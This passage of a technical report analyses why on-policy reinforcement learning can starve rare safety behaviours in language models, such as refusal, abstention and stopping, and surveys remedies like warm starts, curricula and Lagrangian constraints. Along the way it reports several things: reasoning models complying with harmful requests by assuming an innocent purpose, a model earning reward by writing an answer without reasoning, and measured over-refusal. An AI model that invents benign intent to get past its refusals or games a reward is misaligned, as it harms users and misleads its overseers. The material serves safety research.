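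The tendency that preserves common behaviours also makes rare ones harder to learn. If a model shows a behaviour at rate p on a set of prompts, training it to do so every time requires a divergence of at least log(1/p) from the original model. This is 0.05 for a model that refuses 95% of the time and 4.6 for one that refuses 1% of the time. On-policy training can easily preserve refusal in the first model, but it has to change the second much more, using refusals that the model rarely samples.

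Staying close to the starting model doesn't protect a behaviour that the reward penalises on the training prompts. Shi and colleagues' models stopped abstaining on mathematics problems because the reward penalised abstention. But models have little reason to refuse these problems on safety grounds, so the reward rarely penalises refusal directly.

Rarity can also help safety, because training can seldom reinforce harmful answers that the model almost never gives, even where they would score well. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes the model's existing safety training as a filter on what GRPO can explore. This protection depends on how the trainer selects answers. An earlier method took one answer to each of 160 prompts and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single harmful strategy that scored well could enter the training data.

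### Reasoning models that refuse less

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports less reassuring results from testing reasoning models on 313 harmful requests. The reasoning models complied with 60% to 95% of the requests, while the models they were built from complied with fewer than 5%. Most of the reasoning models had learned from supervised examples, but Yong and Bach list two families as trained only by reinforcement. They counted an answer as harmful at a threshold of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so their rates may not be comparable with those of Cho and colleagues.

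The models could still recognise harm. When asked, they classified the same requests as unsafe 95% to 99% of the time. In their reasoning, they often identified a request as harmful and then assumed an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. When Yong and Bach retrained one model with 50 safety examples added to its 1,000 reasoning examples, it refused more than 95% of the requests and kept its reasoning accuracy. This easy recovery suggests that reasoning training had overridden refusal without erasing it. The result isn't evidence of starvation, because the original training did not reward refusal.

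The OLMo checkpoints allow a cleaner comparison, because several reinforcement runs started from the same pretrained model. Its rate of unsafe answers, 39.0% before reinforcement, then depended on the training task:

| Reinforcement task | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 10.3% |
| A mixture of tasks | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% |
| General | 55.7% |

Training on mathematics and code did not weaken safety here, which agrees with Cho and colleagues. But the 45-point range between tasks means on-policy sampling alone doesn't determine what happens to refusal.

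In OLMo's main training sequence, the chat version's unsafe answers increased during preference training. Reinforcement then partly reversed the increase, leaving the rate at 3.9%.

### Rewarding both kinds of correct decision

The simplest way to train a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones is to reward it both for refusing the former and for answering the latter. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), each training prompt is labelled harmful or harmless, and a program checks whether the model refused. The reward depends on whether the model's decision matches the label.

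This works only if the harmless prompts are hard enough. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, used PPO to train a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything. The harmful prompts were the same in both runs, but the harmless ones were either general instructions or rewrites of the harmful prompts with the harmful intent removed:

| Harmless training prompts | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, JailbreakBench | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
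|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 80% | 10% | 17% |
| General instructions | 0% | 67% | 98% |
| Rewritten harmful prompts | 5% | 18% | 57% |

With general instructions, the model stopped complying with harmful requests but refused far more harmless ones. It could satisfy the reward by refusing anything that resembled the harmful prompts, because the harmless training prompts didn't resemble them. With the rewrites, refusing on that basis earned less reward, but the model still refused more than half of the OR-Bench prompts, which are selected to provoke over-refusal. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so some of the figures may be wrong for answers that decline one part of a request and help with the rest.

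The untrained model already refused about a fifth of the harmful requests, which was often enough for reinforcement to raise the rate to nearly all of them. But the model didn't learn to answer harmless prompts that sounded harmful, because the prompts chosen for the first run gave it no reward for doing so. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to a missing reward than to starvation.

Sun and colleagues, whose safety tax results appear above, reward the reasoning as well as the decision. On harmless prompts, the model must run the same safety check as on harmful ones, conclude that the request is acceptable, and then answer it. The model earns a separate reward when its answer agrees with that conclusion. This encourages the model to examine a suspicious request instead of reacting to its wording.

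Rewarding safety can also make answers to harmless prompts less helpful, even when helpfulness has its own reward. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a 1.5B model to consider the harmful reading of a request in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. They scored the reasoning and the answer separately and, at first, added the rewards together. The reward for a safe answer soon levelled off near its maximum. The reward for the reasoning kept rising well beyond what was useful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful, although helpfulness was rewarded throughout. As starvation requires, updates for one goal outweighed those for another, but the behaviour that suffered was helpfulness rather than safety.

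Giving each part of the response its own advantage prevented this. The final model scored 0.930 out of 1 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering ambiguous harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its answers. Kim and Kumar averaged the weights of four runs for each method, so the comparison doesn't show how much single runs vary.

### Harmful requests that a model almost never refuses

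A model with a high average refusal rate can still rarely refuse certain harmful requests. When Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with GRPO, all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups, so those groups produced no gradient from the reward. If every prompt had the same chance of a safe answer, that chance would be about 8%. More likely, the model nearly always refused some prompts and hardly ever refused others. Premise 1 can therefore hold for particular requests even when it fails for refusal in general.

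Their method, Beacon, adds a written safe answer to each harmful prompt and trains the model to imitate it alongside GRPO. It also rewards usefulness on harmless prompts and applies an extra KL penalty to those prompts alone. The table compares it with GRPO, using HarmBench for harmful compliance and XSTest for over-refusal:

| Model | Harmful compliance: start / GRPO / Beacon | Over-refusal: start / GRPO / Beacon |
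|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.2% / 32.6% / 3.2% | 0.8% / 0.8% / 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1% / 27.7% / 4.0% | 0.4% / 2.0% / 1.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57.0% / 31.9% / 30.9% | 1.2% / 6.4% / 0.4% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 52.3% / 18.8% / 20.9% | 0.4% / 25.6% / 0.4% |

The Qwen results look like starvation. Safety improved little when GRPO rewarded safe answers, but improved a lot when the model was given examples it didn't have to sample itself. In the 8B DeepSeek model, GRPO did reduce compliance with harmful requests, but over-refusal rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

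Two results weaken the case for starvation. Harmful compliance was 27.7% after GRPO alone and 23.2% when Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on safe answers before GRPO. If safe answers were being starved, raising their initial rate should have helped more, although Chen and colleagues don't report how much the fine-tuning raised it. Removing the written answers from Beacon also left the share of safe answers during training almost unchanged, at 50.4% compared with 50.6%. Average error on the safety tests rose from 1.9% to 4.7% but stayed far below GRPO's 15.5%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the written answers.

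The GRPO runs also used a KL weight of 1.0, a thousand times DeepSeek's. By Dymetman's formula, with a reward between 0 and 1, a behaviour that starts at 1% could rise to at most 2.7%, and one that starts at 50% could rise to at most 73%. GRPO's rescaling of the rewards loosens this limit, but the strong KL penalty could still explain part of the slow progress.

The runs included an equally strong entropy bonus, which favours varied answers. Chen and colleagues show that when the reward signal vanishes, these two terms flatten the distribution, making each answer's probability proportional to the square root of its starting value. A ratio of 81 to 1 between two answers therefore shrinks to 9 to 1. Their proof assumes that the model can reach only unsafe answers. In that case, unsafe answers become more varied but no less common, as they observed on difficult prompts. Greater variety is therefore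 a poor remedy for rare refusals unless it also produces some safe answers.

### Partial help and stopping

Some requests call for partial help, such as explaining how a medicine works without giving a dangerous dose. A reward that recognises only refusing and answering gives the model no reason to learn this. A finer reward may not be enough either. Suppose partial help earns 1, a full refusal 0.5 and full compliance 0, and the model refuses 95% of the time, complies 4% and gives partial help 1%. The average reward is 0.485, so a refusal scores slightly above average. As in Mei and Osband's example, each answer's logit rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage:

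refusal: 0.95 × 0.015 ≈ 0.014

partial help: 0.01 × 0.515 ≈ 0.005

The logit for refusing rises almost three times as fast as the logit for partial help, so partial help becomes less likely at first even though it gets the highest reward. A model could be slow to learn this more useful response because it already refuses well. Supervised examples of partial help, such as those NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, would weaken this effect by making partial help more common at the start of reinforcement fine-tuning.

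Harmful requests can also be hard to recognize. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, the two safety methods made a model refuse every harmful request that appeared whole in a long document, but the model refused less reliably when it had to piece the request together from fragments. A developer who tests only explicit requests would record a high initial refusal rate and miss the cases where refusals are rare.

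Agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may face the same problem when the right choice is to stop. Programming rewards usually depend on finishing the task, so at first no reward teaches the agent to stop. If a developer adds tasks that reward stopping, they may make up only a small part of the batch, while the rest teach the agent to keep going. Abstention failed to improve under similar conditions, when only 1% of the training problems were unanswerable. The test for hidden malicious instructions in Nemotron 3 Ultra doesn't address this problem, because an agent can pass by ignoring the instruction and finishing the user's task. An agent that stops too often is also of little use, so here too a developer would need to measure both failing to stop and stopping unnecessarily, on tasks where the reason to stop appears only partway through.

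## Curricula, warm starts and constraints as remedies

Each remedy for starvation addresses one of its causes. A warm start raises a behaviour's initial rate, and a curriculum chooses prompts on which the model succeeds more often. Training in stages removes competing updates, while a constraint increases the weight on a behaviour until the behaviour reaches a chosen minimum. If a behaviour recovers when a developer applies only one remedy, that is evidence that the corresponding cause was suppressing it.

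### How much warm-up reinforcement needs

A warm start is a round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of the behaviour, just before reinforcement begins. In groups of eight, raising a behaviour's rate from 1% to 10% increases the share of mixed groups from 8% to 57%, so a modest warm start can multiply the training signal.

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, varied the amount of warm-up. They fine-tuned a 3B Qwen model on 18,000 Sudoku puzzles, saved it at five points, and started the same GRPO run from each. From the checkpoint at 21% of the supervised steps, the reward stayed at zero throughout reinforcement. From the one at 43%, it rose if the model was given the current board at each move, but stayed at zero if the model was given only the starting board and a list of its moves. Sudoku was the only training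 task, so interference between tasks can't explain the failures.

The puzzles had six blanks, which may explain why the threshold was so sharp. If a model fills each blank correctly 30% of the time, independently, it solves 0.07% of the puzzles. At 60% it solves 4.7%, so doubling its accuracy on each blank makes solved puzzles 64 times as common. Abstaining takes fewer correct decisions, so it may need less warm-up. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) used a very short warm-up, ten supervised steps of 128 examples each, because its base models struggled to earn any positive reward.

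Too much warm-up can do harm. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics. Models given eight passes through the supervised data scored better before reinforcement than those given two, but visibly worse after it. In one set of experiments with an 8B Llama model, the score before reinforcement explained only 43% of the variation in the score afterwards. Pass@k at large k predicted the final score better, as did the loss on held-out examples, which rises when a model overfits.

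After a warm start, a developer should check how the model's abstentions are spread across questions, because GRPO can't train abstention on questions where the model always or never abstains.

*SPEAR* (2026) describes a similar peak. It tested increasing shares of a mathematics dataset for supervised training, with the rest used for reinforcement, and results were best when 30% went to supervised training. The decline above 30% may partly be because less data was left for reinforcement. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of research agents, treats the best warm-up length as an open question.

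### What the warm-up examples teach

Warm-up examples can also raise the reward without teaching a skill that transfers. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a 4B agent that first imitated an expert's solutions earned more training reward than one that began with reinforcement, but did no better on new tasks. A warm start based on written critiques gave results on new tasks about 5% better than either. The researchers suspect that imitation taught patterns specific to the training tasks, which reinforcement then amplified. A model that imitates abstentions could likewise learn to say "I don't know" to a certain style of question.

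Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, tested a warm start in which the model acts for itself and learns from a teacher's preferred choice at each point, much as in on-policy distillation. They trained a 4B Qwen model on household tasks in a text-based simulator, with a 32B model as the teacher. Each run had 40 steps of warm-up and 60 of GRPO. The last column gives success on unfamiliar tasks:

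| Warm-up | Source of the actions | Success after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Teacher | 80.3% |
| Supervised, successful examples only | Teacher | 87.8% |
| GRPO | Student | 76.5% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | 96.7% |

A separate run with 100 steps of GRPO and no distinct warm-up stage reached 86.6%, ten points above the run that used GRPO in both stages. So details of the set-up can change the result considerably even when the algorithm stays the same.

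On familiar tasks, the distilled model started reinforcement learning with a success rate of 46.8%, compared with 56.0% for the model warmed up with GRPO. But over the next 20 steps, the distilled model gained 41.8 points, while the GRPO model gained 11.4. The initial success rate alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly a model learns.

Qiao and colleagues also measured the effect of one update using groups in which every attempt failed. At points where the student and teacher preferred different tokens, the log-probability of the teacher's choice rose by 0.183 with on-policy distillation, 0.128 with supervised training and 0.004 with GRPO. Supervision from a teacher can therefore change the model where GRPO provides almost no learning signal.

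Their theory limits how far the student's success rate can differ from the teacher's. If ε is the total KL divergence from the teacher, summed over every token the student writes, the two rates differ by at most √(ε/2). For example, if the teacher succeeds 60% of the time and ε is 0.02, the student must succeed at least 50% of the time. But 1,000 tokens with an average divergence of only 0.001 give ε = 1, which allows a gap of 71 points, so the bound no longer guarantees that this student ever succeeds. The experiments also used only the teacher's most likely token for training, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them. And even a student that follows its teacher closely won't learn to abstain if the teacher rarely does.

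### Choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty

A curriculum can favour prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.21 at 30%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A trainer that chose prompts in proportion to this variance would pick a prompt with a 1% success rate about 25 times less often than one with a 50% success rate.

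Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a 3B Qwen model. At each step, they sampled 16 answers per problem, kept problems with success rates in a chosen range, and refilled the batch to a fixed size. Average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 26.3% without a filter, 27.3% when they removed only zero-gradient groups, and 30.1% when they kept problems with success rates between 30% and 70%.

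Models trained with filters that removed only easy or only hard problems scored below models trained with ordinary GRPO. This happened even when the filter dropped only problems the model got wrong on every sample, which contribute nothing to the reward gradient. Small gaps between the filters could therefore be chance. The largest reported gain, ten points on AIME, amounts to three problems out of 30.

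Bae and colleagues justify the rule with a lower bound of p(1 − p)/(2β²) on the KL divergence between the starting policy and the best policy under a KL penalty. The derivation relies on an approximation that holds only for large β. With β = 0.1 and a success rate of 50%, the formula gives a lower bound of 12.5, but the exact divergence is 4.3. At a success rate of 1%, the exact divergence is 5.3, so the policy has further to move when the behaviour is rarer. The variance p(1 − p) measures the strength of the current signal rather than how much the model still has to learn.

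The filter can remove almost all the prompts that would teach a rare safety behaviour. If a model abstains on an unanswerable question 1% of the time, the chance that the question passes, with between 30% and 70% of 16 answers being abstentions, is about four in ten million. A mathematics problem that the model solves 50% of the time passes the same filter 92% of the time.

The remedy is to set a target for each behaviour. A developer could reserve 10% of the batch for unanswerable questions and rank those questions only against each other. Training might start with questions that are obviously missing a number, on which the model abstains 10% of the time, and move to subtler flaws as its abstention rate rises. The reserved share must apply to the prompts that remain after filtering, as in *Multi-Task GRPO*.

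Rare successes can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, two Qwen mathematics models learned more from easy and medium problems alone than from the full dataset, which also contained hard ones. The researchers then trained a model on one problem at a time. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved its accuracy on other problems, while some hard ones sharply reduced it. On one geometry problem, the model earned the full reward by writing the correct number without any reasoning. A rewarded abstention can be accidental too, so a developer should read the first rewarded examples before increasing their weight.

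Training only on hard problems doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model on 40,000 mathematics problems, then trained it further on 5,700 problems it had failed to solve in 20 attempts. Its average accuracy on five tests fell from 65.0% to 63.6%. Mixing in easier problems made little difference (63.1%), but adding partial solutions to the hard ones, which made success more likely, raised accuracy to 67.0%. These were standard tests, so the scores don't show how many of the hard problems the model learned.

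### Ordering tasks by how easily a model forgets them

In *OMNI-THINKER*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used forgetting to decide the order of training. They first trained a separate copy of a 7B Qwen model on each of four tasks and measured how its performance on the others changed. Coding gained about one point on average from training on another task, and creative writing lost 4.6. They then trained one model on the tasks in order, from the least to the most forgettable: coding, mathematics, general questions and creative writing. Writing scores are win rates against a GPT-4 model, and the rest are accuracy:

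| Task | Before training | All tasks mixed | Least forgettable first | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 29.6% | 32.1% | 35.4% | 32.7% |
| Mathematics | 55.9% | 58.2% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| General questions | 41.5% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| Creative writing | 74.2% | 83.0% | 84.2% | 75.0% |

The order mattered most for general questions. In the reversed run, where mathematics and coding came after the general questions, accuracy on general questions ended far below its starting level. The test required an exact match with the reference answer, so some of the loss may be due to a change in how the model wrote its answers. The staged and mixed runs are harder to compare, because the mixed run had a KL penalty of 0.02 and the staged run had none.

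None of the four tasks rewarded abstention or refusal. If abstention is easily forgotten, the same rule would put it last, so that no later stage could weaken it. But the earlier stages could make it too rare to learn. Suppose a model abstains on 10% of unanswerable questions and each of three earlier stages halves that rate. By the final stage it would abstain on only 1.25%, and the share of eight-response groups containing both abstentions and answers would have fallen from 57% to 10%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a first stage that never rewarded abstention eliminated it, and the second stage couldn't bring it back. A developer who leaves abstention until last should therefore give the model a warm start on it just before that stage, or include some prompts that reward abstention in every earlier stage.

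### Staged and mixed training in developers' pipelines

Developers disagree about whether to mix tasks. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), training on one domain after another erodes earlier gains, so the models' developers mix reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks at every stage. They start with more reasoning and general tasks, then increase the share of coding and agent tasks.

*Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a problem closer to starvation. Mixed training often slowed progress in particular domains, because the model could use many updates for small gains in harder skills. The Nanbeige developers therefore gave each domain its own stage. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) also reports that mixing domains often made results worse. The LongCat developers trained separate experts for science and mathematics, code, and agent tasks, merged them, and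 finished with a general reinforcement stage.

Training in separate stages doesn't remove every conflict. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that ordering the stages well greatly reduced forgetting, but scores still drifted as the number of environments grew. For example, preference training could partly reduce a model's ability to follow precise instructions. NVIDIA added on-policy distillation from several teachers to restore the balance between capabilities.

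*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) puts distillation before mixed reinforcement, arguing that mixed reinforcement otherwise has to combine skills and improve them at the same time. The distilled model already matched or beat ordinary mixed training, and its developers then used reinforcement to try to surpass its teachers. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* also describes using mixed reinforcement before training specialists. The models differ in size, data and purpose, so the reports can't establish which arrangement is best. They do show that several developers changed their pipelines because they considered the slow or negative progress under mixed training serious enough.

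When safety training happens also matters. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists preference training first, then instruction following, mathematics and code, while the Nanbeige and LongCat developers put alignment in the last stage. The position of preference training is only a rough guide to where safety training belongs, since Nanbeige's final stage covers tasks such as creative writing and role-play.

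The stage-by-stage measurements of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 give better evidence. Both models learned their safety behaviour before reinforcement. OLMo 3's refusals largely survived it, but Tülu 3's abstention declined. Teaching a safety behaviour early therefore seems risky mainly when later rewards penalise it, as correctness rewards penalise abstaining.

### Constraints set a floor

A developer can set the level a safety behaviour must reach as a constraint and let the algorithm adjust the reward weight, rather than guess a fixed weight in advance. Dai, Pan and colleagues brought this approach to preference training in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximised helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit.

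The method uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, as the weight on the constraint. If the constraint is not met, λ grows, and if the model does better than required, λ shrinks. For a floor of 40% on abstention over unanswerable questions, a simple version of the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(0.4 − a))

where a is the current abstention rate and η controls how fast λ changes. (*Safe RLHF* updates the logarithm of λ, which keeps it positive.) Between updates of λ, the model trains to maximise its task reward plus λa. With η = 2 and a starting λ of 0.5, two hypothetical runs might go like this:

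| Update | Abstention when sampled | λ | Abstention when never sampled | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 | 0% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.4 | 0% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3 | 0% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.1 | 0% | 3.7 |

In the first run, λ rises until abstention passes the floor and then falls. In the second, it keeps rising with no effect, because λ multiplies the gradient from sampled abstentions, and that gradient is zero when the batch contains none.

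Very rare behaviours are hard to reinforce because the model seldom produces them, not because they need too large a weight. By Dymetman's formula with β = 0.5, a behaviour that starts at 1% needs a reward of about 2.1 to reach 40%, and one that starts at one in a million needs only 6.7. But at 64 answers per step, the model would take more than 15,000 steps on average to produce the first example of the rarer behaviour.

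A very large λ can also cause trouble when that example appears. After 100 updates without an abstention, λ in the second run would be about 80. A lone abstention in a group of eight has a GRPO advantage of 2.6, and multiplying it by λ would give more than 200. Gradient clipping would limit the size of the step, but this one answer would largely determine its direction, even if the model had abstained for a bad reason. Capping λ reduces this risk, and a warm start makes such a large weight unnecessary.

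Under GRPO, the developer must also apply λ to the advantage, because normalisation can cancel a change in reward size. Agnihotri's later method also keeps secondary goals above chosen thresholds, but a threshold cannot supply missing examples in any on-policy method.

A constraint can still be a useful test. If abstention is common enough to sample and rises with λ, its weight was too low. If λ keeps growing even though the batch contains many abstentions, the floor may be incompatible with the other goals, or the checker may be rejecting valid abstentions.

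### What to log during training

An overall reward curve can rise while a rare behaviour disappears, so a developer needs separate measurements for each behaviour. The most useful are its success rate, the share of zero-gradient groups, and the size of its gradient compared with the total. For abstention, the patterns might look like this:

| Abstention rate | Groups | Abstention gradient | Likely problem |
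|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Almost none contain an abstention | Near zero | Too few samples |
| Flat or falling | Many are mixed | Small beside the total, or opposed by it | Other updates outweigh it |
| Falling | Many are mixed | Lowers abstention by itself | Faulty reward or checker |
| Rising, with more needless abstentions | Many are mixed | Strong | Trade-off, or too few answerable prompts |

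The developer should count groups before dynamic sampling discards any, and separate those in which every attempt failed from those in which every attempt succeeded. The developer should also measure success rates on both unanswerable and answerable questions, or on both harmful and harmless requests.

Single training steps are too noisy for measuring rare behaviours. With 64 answers per step and an abstention rate of 1%, the expected number of abstentions over 50 steps is 32, give or take about 6, compared with 64 at a rate of 2%. Averaging over 50 steps can therefore reveal a doubling that no single step would show. Gradients need the same averaging, and Wu and colleagues' method of comparing two halves of a batch keeps noise from being mistaken for signal.

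Another check is to compare the success rate with the share of mixed groups. If each response has an independent 1% chance of being an abstention, about 15% of groups of 16 should be mixed. If only 2% are, most of the abstentions come from a few questions on which the model nearly always abstains, and the average rate overstates how much the model can learn from the rest.

Once a behaviour stops appearing in samples, the success rate stays close to 0% even if the behaviour is still becoming rarer. A developer can detect further decline by tracking the log-probability of a fixed answer, such as "I don't know", on a few hundred unanswerable questions. A fall from −7 to −14 means that the answer has gone from about one in a thousand samples to one in a million. In a reasoning model, the developer has to sample the model's reasoning first and then measure the log-probability of the answer, because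 the reasoning largely determines the answer.
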